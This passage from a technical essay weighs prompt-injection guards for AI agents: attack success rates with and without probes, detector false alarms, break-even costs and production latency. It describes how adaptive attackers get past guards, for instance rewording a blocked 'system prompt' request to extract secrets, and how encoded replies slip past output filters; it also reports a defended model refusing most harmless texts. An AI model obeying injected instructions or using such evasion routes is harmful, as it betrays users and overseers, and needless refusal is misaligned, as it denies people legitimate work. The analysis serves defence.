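| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 6.04% | 3.82% | 37% | 7 → 7 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 1.46% | 35% | 4 → 4 |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.82% | 0.46% | 44% | 4 → 3 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.54% | 0.25% | 54% | 1 → 1 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.39% | 0.43% | −10% | 1 → 1 |

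The relative reduction mostly persists as the baseline success rate falls. In coding, the probes cut successful attempts on the Opus and Sonnet models by 55% to 76%, although the baselines ranged from 17% down to 0.3%. The absolute reduction fell from 13 percentage points to less than 0.2. In computer use, the relative reduction was 28% to 54% in six of the seven rows. In the seventh, Opus 5 without thinking, successes rose from 11 to 12 in 2,800 attempts, which is noise.

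Mythos 5 is a more serious exception. In coding, the probes reduced successful attacks on it only from about 36 to 33 in 8,000 attempts. If they had caught 70%, as they did on Opus 4.8 with thinking, about 11 would have remained. The attacks that work on Mythos 5 may be the ones the probes tend to miss. Successful attacks also cluster in a few scenarios, so one or two scenarios could account for much of the gap by chance.

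The type of work made a larger difference than the baseline. On Opus 4.8 with thinking, the probes caught 70% of otherwise successful attempts in coding but only 28% in computer use, though the baselines were almost the same. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. In computer use, injections can reach the model through screenshots, which may be harder to inspect than text.

The lowest coding rates may understate the risk, because Anthropic optimised the attacker on an earlier set of models and then used it on the new ones, whose particular weaknesses it could not learn. In the public competition, attacks found on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker trained directly on Opus 5 might well have succeeded more than 0.56% of the time. Anthropic also does not describe training the attacker against the probes, so the probes may reduce attack success less against someone trying to evade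 them.

### Many attempts on the same target

In each scenario, the attacker makes 200 attempts on a single target, and the last column of the table counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. By this measure, the probes helped in coding but not in computer use. Across the seven computer-use rows, the attacker succeeded in 33 scenarios in total without the probes and 33 with them.

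Opus 5 with thinking illustrates why. Without the probes, roughly 15 computer-use attacks on it succeeded, all in one scenario, where they made up about 7.5% of the 200 attempts. With the probes, about 7 of the 200 attempts in that scenario still worked. The probes halved the success rate per attempt, but the attacker still got through, because even a 3.5% chance per attempt makes at least one success almost certain over 200 attempts. In the other 13 scenarios, no attack succeeded even without the probes, so the probes could not improve the result.

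In coding, the probes' benefit also differs less between strong and weak models when measured by scenarios rather than attempts. The probes prevented 13.3 successes per 100 attempts on Opus 4.8 without thinking and 0.4 on Opus 5 with thinking, a 35-fold difference. But they protected 12 of the 40 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 9 on Opus 5. Against a persistent attacker, they therefore helped the stronger model nearly as much as the weaker one, which is consistent with the arithmetic of repeated attempts.

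An older card shows a similar pattern with a weaker model. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If that test also had 14 scenarios, the safeguards protected three of the 11 in which attacks would otherwise have succeeded.

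Results from different cards are hard to compare because the tests change. In the same report, no coding attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, even over 200 attempts. In the newer test, 7–17% of coding attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model. The attacks and scenarios probably became harder, so a developer can't assume from two cards that a model's resistance has improved or worsened.

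Allowing the attacker two hundred attempts also makes the test demanding. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact deployment and risks detection with every attempt. That holds for an attack on one company's coding agent, but it is less reassuring for an injection on a public web page, which thousands of agents might read with no further work by the attacker.

### Browser use with a second layer

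For web browsing, Anthropic tested a stronger set of safeguards called auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The results therefore don't measure the effect of an input guard alone. The test covers 129 scenarios written by professional attackers, with ten attempts in each.

| Model | ASR per attempt, no safeguards | With auto mode | Scenarios with a success, without → with auto mode |
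|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 29.7% | 0% | 71 → 0 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.8% | 0.08% | 60 → 1 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 4.30% | 0% | 15 → 0 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 3.70% | 0% | 11 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 1.01% | 0% | 7 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.93% | 0% | 9 → 0 |

The 3.70% for Opus 5 is a rate per attempt, while the often-quoted zero out of 129 counts scenarios. By scenario, the unguarded rate is 11 out of 129, or 8.5%. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate behind auto mode could be as high as about 2.3%. Auto mode protected all 11 vulnerable scenarios, but with so few of them, its true catch rate could be as low as about 70%. The evidence is much stronger for Opus 4.8, where auto mode protected 80 of 81 vulnerable scenarios.

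Auto mode stopped almost every attack, so its absolute benefit on each model nearly equals that model's baseline, from 31.4 points on Opus 4.8 to 0.9 on Sonnet 5. The relative reduction is close to 100% on every model. With so few attacks getting through, these results can't show whether the safeguards work less well on the attacks that beat strong models.

Anthropic says that the two layers fail independently because they act at different points. Acting at different points makes shared failures less likely but doesn't guarantee independence, and the card reports no browser results for either layer alone. The probes may have stopped nearly all of the attacks, or they may just as well have stopped a third, as in computer use, with the check on actions catching the rest.

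The May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 adds two earlier models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, the unguarded rates with thinking were 50.7% on Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% on Mythos Preview. Safeguards lowered the rate on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, a relative reduction of 98%, compared with more than 99% for auto mode in the later card.

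The Mythos results are another reason to keep a guard in case the model changes. Without safeguards, five times as many attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 as against its predecessor, Mythos Preview. With auto mode on, no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks, always runs with the probes, so the rates measured without them don't apply to its users. Anthropic removed the probes for the test to see how the model behaves on its own. In an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and compared the new version with the configuration it had first launched. Comparing whole configurations can track progress, but it can't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model.

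### Newer models and other developers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better in every reported test of prompt injection, but cautions that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mainly because of attacks in graphical interfaces. Most of these tests left out the production safeguards, so they measure the models' baseline resistance.

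The Opus 5 card compares models from several developers on a benchmark drawn from the public competition. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic and its partners chose because they tended to work on many models. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
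| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | – | 43.9% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the drop from 5.5% to 2.0% alongside the zero in browser tests. The browser result involves safeguards, but the 2.0% was measured without any. A guard in front of Opus 5 could prevent at most 2 successes per 100 targets on this benchmark, while one in front of GPT-5.6 Luna could prevent up to 44.

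The comparison between companies is less even than it looks in the table. Anthropic tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may already include filters. If they do, the models alone are more susceptible than these rates indicate, and the filters already block some of the attacks that a new guard would stop. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, and it chose which benchmark to report after retiring an older one on which its models had reached the top.

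OpenAI's own published results are narrower. According to VentureBeat, the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection, which tests known attacks against connectors (the links between a model and outside services such as email). The card reports a robustness score, where higher is better, so readers have to subtract it from 100% before comparing it with an attack success rate. A high score on known attacks is compatible with the 20.8% attack success rate that Anthropic measured for the same model over 15 attempts, because a model can learn to resist familiar attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

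Google's models have also become harder to attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Training may explain some of the difference, since Google's report on defending Gemini found that adversarial training can improve robustness. But the attackers had targeted Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison favors the newer model.

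### Nine configurations against an attacker that learns

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past many published defences against jailbreaks and injections. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues measured how long several common defences last. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems.

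In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a system prompt containing three secrets, such as a database access code, and a second copy of the model tried to extract them through direct injections. In each round, the attacker sent ten prompts, kept the five most successful, and rewrote them for the next round. It also learned from refusals. After the guard blocked a request for the "system prompt", for example, the attacker asked for the "prompt instructions" instead and got part of the text.

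The input guard had two stages: a set of text patterns and a classifier that also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how many attacks each configuration withstood before the model revealed, or came close to revealing, all three secrets.

| Defence | Attacks before a critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | about 90 |
| Input guard | about 390 |
| Security rules in the prompt | about 490 |
| Marks around the user's text | about 840 |
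| Instruction hierarchy in the prompt | about 2,470 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | about 2,770 |
| All of the above together | none in 5,000 |
| Output filter, alone or with all of the above | none in any run |

The input guard failed first, even though it was the only defence in the upper part of the table that didn't rely on the base model. It made the attacker send about four times as many prompts, which helps if each prompt risks detection but matters little if the attacker can automate everything. Each configuration had only one long run, so the order in which they failed could change with another attempt.

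The input guard and the prompt defences together did much better than any of them alone. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and none of those leaks included a secret. But Deep and colleagues didn't test the combined prompt defences without the input guard, so we can't tell how much the guard added.

Deep and colleagues mainly conclude that developers should rely on output filtering, which blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. The filter had a perfect record, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers counted a leak only when exact pieces of the system prompt appeared in the reply, and the filter blocked such replies. A reply that spelled out a secret one character at a time, or in a simple code, could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for encoded text. This kind of filter also can't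 stop an agent from making a payment.

The researchers tested other models only without defenses. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all three secrets within 100 attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 3,000 to do so. However, each model attacked itself, so Claude may have lasted longer because it was a better defender or because it was a worse attacker. Testing the input guard in front of Claude would have shown whether a guard delays leaks for longer when the model behind it already resists attacks. The researchers list this test as future work.

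### What counts of blocked attacks leave out

An operator can usually see how many texts a guard has blocked in production, but as with ChannelGuard's blocks on Llama, that number doesn't show how many hijackings the guard prevented. Suppose a guard blocks 10,000 genuine injections in a month, and that they would have worked as often as a single attempt in the Gray Swan benchmark. The guard would have prevented about 310 hijackings if the model behind it were GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 20 if it were Claude Opus 5. The benchmark's attacks were selected for their success on many models, so ordinary injections would probably work less often.

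Persistent attackers distort the block count further. Someone who sends 200 versions of an injection to the same agent can produce 200 blocks, although at most one target was at risk. The count excludes successful evasions, so a month with fewer blocks could mean either that attackers gave up or that they found wording the guard doesn't recognise.

Switching the guard off for some users would give a direct comparison but would expose them to harm. A safer method is to replay a random sample of the blocked texts on the unguarded model in a sandbox, with copies of the original tools and no access to real accounts. For a model like Opus 5, the sample has to be large, since 1,500 texts with a 0.2% success rate would yield only about three successful attacks. The operator would also need to replay texts the guard let through, which include any attacks it missed. Replaying each text only once would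 still understate the guard's value against an attacker who, without the guard, would have learned from the model's replies and tried again.

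## Measurements of false alarms and lost work

A guard raises as many false alarms in front of a strong model as in front of a weak one, but it prevents far fewer hijackings.

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its guard has a false positive rate of 1%. The guard blocks about 10,000 harmless inputs. If 50% of the attacks would succeed against the model without the guard, and the guard catches 90% of those, it prevents 45 hijackings, or one for every 222 harmless inputs it blocks. If only 0.2% of the attacks would succeed, and the guard catches half of those, it prevents 0.1 hijackings on average, or one for about every 100,000 harmless inputs it blocks.

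### The break-even condition

Let *q* be the share of inputs that are attacks, *f* the false positive rate, *L* the average loss from a successful attack, *b* the cost of blocking one harmless input, and *r* the cost of running the guard on one input. The guard pays for itself if

$$q\,a\,c\,L>(1-q)\,f\,b+r .$$

The left side is the loss that the guard prevents per input, and the right side is what it costs. If running the guard costs almost nothing, the condition becomes

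$$\frac{L}{b}>\frac{(1-q)\,f}{q\,a\,c}.$$

The last column of the table gives this break-even ratio for the two models in the example, at different attack frequencies and false positive rates.

| Base model | Attacks per million inputs | False positive rate | Harmless inputs blocked | Hijackings prevented | Break-even *L*/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 1% | 9,999 | 45 | 222 |
| Strong | 100 | 1% | 9,999 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
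| Strong | 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Strong | 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 10 | 990 |
| Strong | 10,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 10 | 99 |

If blocking a harmless input wastes a dollar of someone's time, the guard is worth using on the weak model when a hijacking costs more than $222. On the strong model, a hijacking has to cost more than $100,000. A guard on the strong model is therefore not worth using for a shop's support bot that could at worst give away a discount code, but it may be for an agent that can pay large invoices. If 1% of inputs are attacks and the false positive rate is 0.1%, the guard is worth using on the strong model even when a hijacking costs $100.

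The baseline in this calculation is the attack success rate of the whole system before the new guard is added. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that 0.81% of submissions in the first phase of the LLMail-Inject challenge, and 0.34% in the second, achieved everything the attacker wanted. Those submissions faced existing defences, so adding another guard to such a system would be about as hard to justify as guarding a strong model.

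The condition also leaves out attacks that the guard blocks although the model would have resisted them. If the injection sits in an email that the user needs, blocking the email interrupts legitimate work. Counting every block as an interruption changes the break-even ratio to

$$\frac{(1-q)\,f+q\,d}{q\,a\,c},$$

which can't fall below *d*/(*ac*) however common attacks become. With a detection rate of 90%, the ratio in the last row of the table rises from 99 to about 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this problem with Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks. A filter that removes only the injected passage, as DataFilter does, avoids most of this cost.

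### How much work a false alarm destroys

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how false alarms affect task completion by agents that act in a physical environment. It tested jailbreak guards, so its results don't show how well a guard stops injections, but a false alarm from either kind of guard interrupts a task in much the same way. The unguarded agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks. One guard, EMBGuard, had a false positive rate of 26.8% when it checked the agent's plans using text alone, and completion fell to 45.2%. When the guard also received the agent's camera image, its false positive rate was 18.1% and completion was 50.7%.

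If every false alarm ended a task that the agent had an average chance of completing, the completion rates would be 45.3% and 50.7%. The measured rates are almost identical to these, so a false alarm in this setting seems to end the whole task.

False alarms also add up when a guard checks many inputs during an agent's task. If an agent reads 20 harmless tool outputs during a task and the guard has an independent 1% chance of flagging each, 18% of tasks will contain at least one false alarm. If the chance is 0.1%, 2% of tasks will.

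### Harmless text that contains trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, showed that detectors often react to single words. They ranked words by frequency in collections of injections and harmless text, and looked for words that ranked much higher among the injections. A language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o mini then wrote harmless sentences containing the remaining words, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. The resulting test set, NotInject, has 339 texts, divided equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

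Protect AI's classifier flagged a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, because it gave the word "ignore" far too much weight. Li and Liu tested four open detectors, including Protect AI's and Meta's first Prompt Guard, on NotInject, a set of harmless texts. Each detector flagged more than 40% of the texts. Llama Guard 3 and the commercial Lakera Guard raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

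To reduce such errors, Li and Liu fed their own detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens and retrained the detector on them. The retrained detector averaged over 83% accuracy across ordinary text, attacks and NotInject.

This detector later became PIGuard, which left agents on AgentDyn unable to complete most of their tasks. Correcting its reaction to individual words evidently did not enable it to recognise harmless instructions that an agent needs to follow.

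Newer guards raise far fewer false alarms on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports none for its own LLaDA-Guard and a rate between 0% and 3.5% for Qwen3Guard, depending on the number of trigger words. The rate for IBM's Granite guard rises from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. These are general safety classifiers, though, and a low false alarm rate is of little use if the guard also misses most injections. Qwen3Guard stopped only about a quarter of successful attacks in INFUSE.

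### Detection at very low false positive rates

Since harmless inputs usually far outnumber attacks, Jacob and colleagues argued that a deployable detector needs an extremely low false positive rate. They fine-tuned detectors on one group of datasets and tested them on about 24,000 texts from other datasets, with different injection phrases. For each detector, they chose thresholds that gave false positive rates from 1% down to 0.05%.

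| Detector | Detection at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| Protect AI (v2) | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

At its default threshold, Prompt Guard detected 22.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.9%. Meta had reported 71% detection with a false positive rate of 1% on its own data.

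These results are somewhat optimistic because Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the same data they used for testing, which they acknowledge was a mistake. The rates at 0.05% are also uncertain because they correspond to at most 12 false alarms.

In the example with 100 attacks per million inputs, the larger PromptShield detector would flag about 95 attacks and 10,000 harmless inputs at a false positive rate of 1%. At 0.1%, it would flag 65 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, so even then only about 6% of its alarms would be real attacks.

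The better threshold depends on the base model. Raising the guard's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% catches about 29 more attacks and blocks 9,000 more harmless inputs. Suppose the guard is equally likely to catch attacks that would succeed without it and attacks that would fail. If the model's baseline attack success rate is 50%, the extra blocks are worthwhile when a hijacking does more than about 610 times as much harm as a false alarm. At a baseline of 0.2%, the hijacking must do more than about 153,000 times as much harm. A developer who upgrades the model and keeps the guard should therefore usually make the guard less sensitive.

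### Thresholds on unfamiliar data

A threshold that gives few false alarms on familiar data may give more on unfamiliar data. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors on 694 texts from three public datasets and chose each threshold using 149 other texts from the same datasets. They then tested the detectors, with the thresholds fixed, on another 149 texts from those datasets and on three unfamiliar sets. They repeated the experiment with three different divisions of the familiar data.

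The table gives the average macro-F1 at the frozen threshold, and then the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless texts. Random guessing on the unfamiliar sets would give about 0.5. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small neural language models.

| Test data | Word-frequency classifier | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 / 28% | 0.95 / 55% | 0.93 / 74% |
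| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.50 / 11% | 0.75 / 44% | 0.75 / 34% |
| Injections and NotInject | 0.81 / 23% | 0.64 / 11% | 0.73 / 35% |
| A standard injection benchmark | 0.67 / 4% | 0.64 / 10% | 0.64 / 10% |

The neural detectors scored much higher than the simple word-frequency classifier on familiar data, but the word-frequency classifier had the highest macro-F1 on the set containing NotInject. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner that uses Protect AI's classifier, scored 0.72 on the standard benchmark and 0.45 on the NotInject set, which is worse than guessing. The first unfamiliar set tests for harmful requests, so it is weaker evidence about injections than the other two.

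The detection rates at a 1% false positive rate probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Akinrele and Gowda took them from a separate curve for each test set, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for each set using its labels. An operator with a fixed threshold wouldn't know its false positive rate on new traffic. Macro-F1 doesn't show that rate either, because it combines false alarms and missed attacks in one score.

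In *PIDS-Bench*, a DeBERTa detector flagged 1.2% of harmless texts resembling its training data, but 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security or AI instructions, drawn from public collections. None of the three detectors trained for the benchmark had a threshold that brought the false positive rate on these prompts below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above. Moving the threshold had little effect because many harmless texts received scores typical of obvious attacks.

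Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on public prompts. Prompt Guard 2, an off-the-shelf detector, flagged only 15% of the difficult harmless prompts, but it caught only 37% of ordinary attacks.

The 31% is from a stress test and isn't an estimate for normal traffic. But if 5% of an application's harmless inputs resembled the stress-test prompts and the rest resembled the training data, the overall false positive rate would be 2.7%, more than double the rate for inputs resembling the training data alone. False positives can also vary by subject. A word-frequency classifier in PIDS-Bench flagged 25% of harmless legal texts and no harmless medical ones, so a law firm could lose far more work to the same guard than a hospital.

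Better training data can reduce false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that read a model's internal state and send suspicious tool outputs to a slower check. Standard probes flagged 41–80% of conversations that contained no injection. Adding copies of the training conversations with the injection removed, along with harmless text formatted like an injection, cut this to 4–27% across six models.

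The new probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent when the threshold was set on normal traffic, which directly measures *c*. In applications that were not in the training data, false alarms stayed low but detection varied. Probes aren't separate input guards, but the same training data also improved a filter that reads only text.

### False alarms and delay in production

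*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's guard for its customer-facing agents, which is among the best-documented production systems. The guard gives a language model a list of what the agent is for and has it check whether each user message and each reply fits. The paper reports that the guard blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. Uber measured these rates itself, and the guard's task is broader than detecting injections. Pal and colleagues tested it against malicious users but not against injections hidden in tool outputs.

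Pal and colleagues chose a guard model that was slightly slower and let through more attacks than a smaller one because it blocked far fewer legitimate requests. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, took a median of 81 milliseconds per message but approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests. The model they chose has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It took 95 milliseconds and approved 99–100% of legitimate requests, but let through 15% of attacks, compared with 11% for the smaller model.

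They also tried adding a list of forbidden requests to the list of permitted ones, using their own benchmark of 2,180 messages. This raised detection of attacks from 97.0% to 99.2%, but it also raised false blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%. At those rates, if 100 of every million inputs were attacks, the extra list would catch about two more attacks per million inputs and block about 46,000 more harmless inputs.

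After optimising the software around the model, Pal and colleagues measured delays, excluding network time, with a median of 19–25 milliseconds and 90% of calls finishing within about 61 milliseconds. The guard can be this fast because it outputs a single word and because the system can reuse earlier computation for the roughly 93% of the input that is the same every time. The system rejects prompts that are too long, 2.1% of those in production, before the guard's model reads them. That share is more than twice the reported rate of false blocks, so the reported rate presumably excludes these rejections.

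*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports an even lower median latency of 14.3 milliseconds for a compact guard, though latency depends heavily on the hardware and software running the guard.

A less optimised system can be hundreds of times slower. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) put NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails around a model that analyses security alerts, running on one desktop-class machine. With the guardrails, detection of malicious log entries, mostly built from jailbreak prompts, rose from 25.0% to 94.5%, and the median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

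An input check accounts for only part of that delay. Each request that passes requires three calls in sequence, to check the input, answer it and check the answer. A blocked request needed only the first call and took about half a second, so harmless requests waited longest. Koutidis and colleagues also tried using a small model to decide which requests needed the full check. This reduced the median to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58%.

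The guard blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. With a single false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or nearly 6,000 blocked lines per million.

### Keeping a guard on a strong model

One argument for keeping the guard is that it insures against a change of model, as the results on borrowed safety and on Claude Mythos 5 already suggested. The guard can stay in place when the model changes because, as Jacob and colleagues point out, a detector works with an existing model without retraining it.

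If there is a 1% chance that the weak model replaces the strong one in the example without anyone noticing, the guard would prevent an expected 0.55 hijackings per million inputs instead of 0.1. The break-even ratio would then fall from 100,000 to about 18,000. This protection is valuable, but it justifies the false alarms only if they are rare or hijackings are very harmful.

The case for using a guard as insurance against new attacks is weaker. In Akinrele and Gowda's tests, the neural detectors caught only about 10% of the attacks in the standard injection benchmark when set to a false positive rate of 1%. A guard trained on published attacks may well miss a new attack that defeats a strong model.

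A developer could instead limit what a hijacked agent can do. In the system that Koutidis and colleagues built, the model can only choose from six kinds of action, such as blocking a network address or quarantining a file, and can't write commands. Ordinary software checks the details and fills in a fixed template. In a live exercise with three simulated attacks, the model sometimes chose the wrong target or the wrong kind of action. The checks stopped every error of this kind that the researchers observed.

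The test covered only three attacks, and an attacker can still manipulate which action and target the model chooses. The researchers also kept the guard in place. But limits of this kind work even when an injection gets past both the guard and the model.

Limits reduce *L*, the loss from each successful attack, and so reduce how much a guard can save. Suppose the strong model controls payments of up to $250,000 and receives 100 attacks per million inputs. Without protection, the expected loss is $50,000 per million inputs. The guard halves this to $25,000 but adds about $10,000 in lost work, at a dollar per false block. If a person instead has to approve every payment above $1,000 and never approves a fraudulent one, the expected loss falls to at most $200, plus the cost of the approvals. At a dollar each, approvals cost less overall than the guard if no more than about 3.5% of inputs need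 one. Adding the guard to this limit would save at most $100 and cost about $10,000 in lost work.

Training the model to resist injections can also cause false alarms. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that a model trained with StruQ, a method that teaches it to separate instructions from data, refused about 70% of 61 harmless texts containing trigger words. One of the texts was a note about ignoring spacing differences between two versions of a file.

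The case for a guard is stronger when the agent needs broad powers, as a coding agent often does, because restricting the agent to a short list of permitted actions would make it much less useful. The developer can first run the guard in what Pal and colleagues call shadow mode, where it records its verdicts without blocking anything. This lets the developer measure the false positive rate on the application's own traffic and keeps the guard ready for a change of model, but the guard won't stop any attacks until someone turns blocking on.
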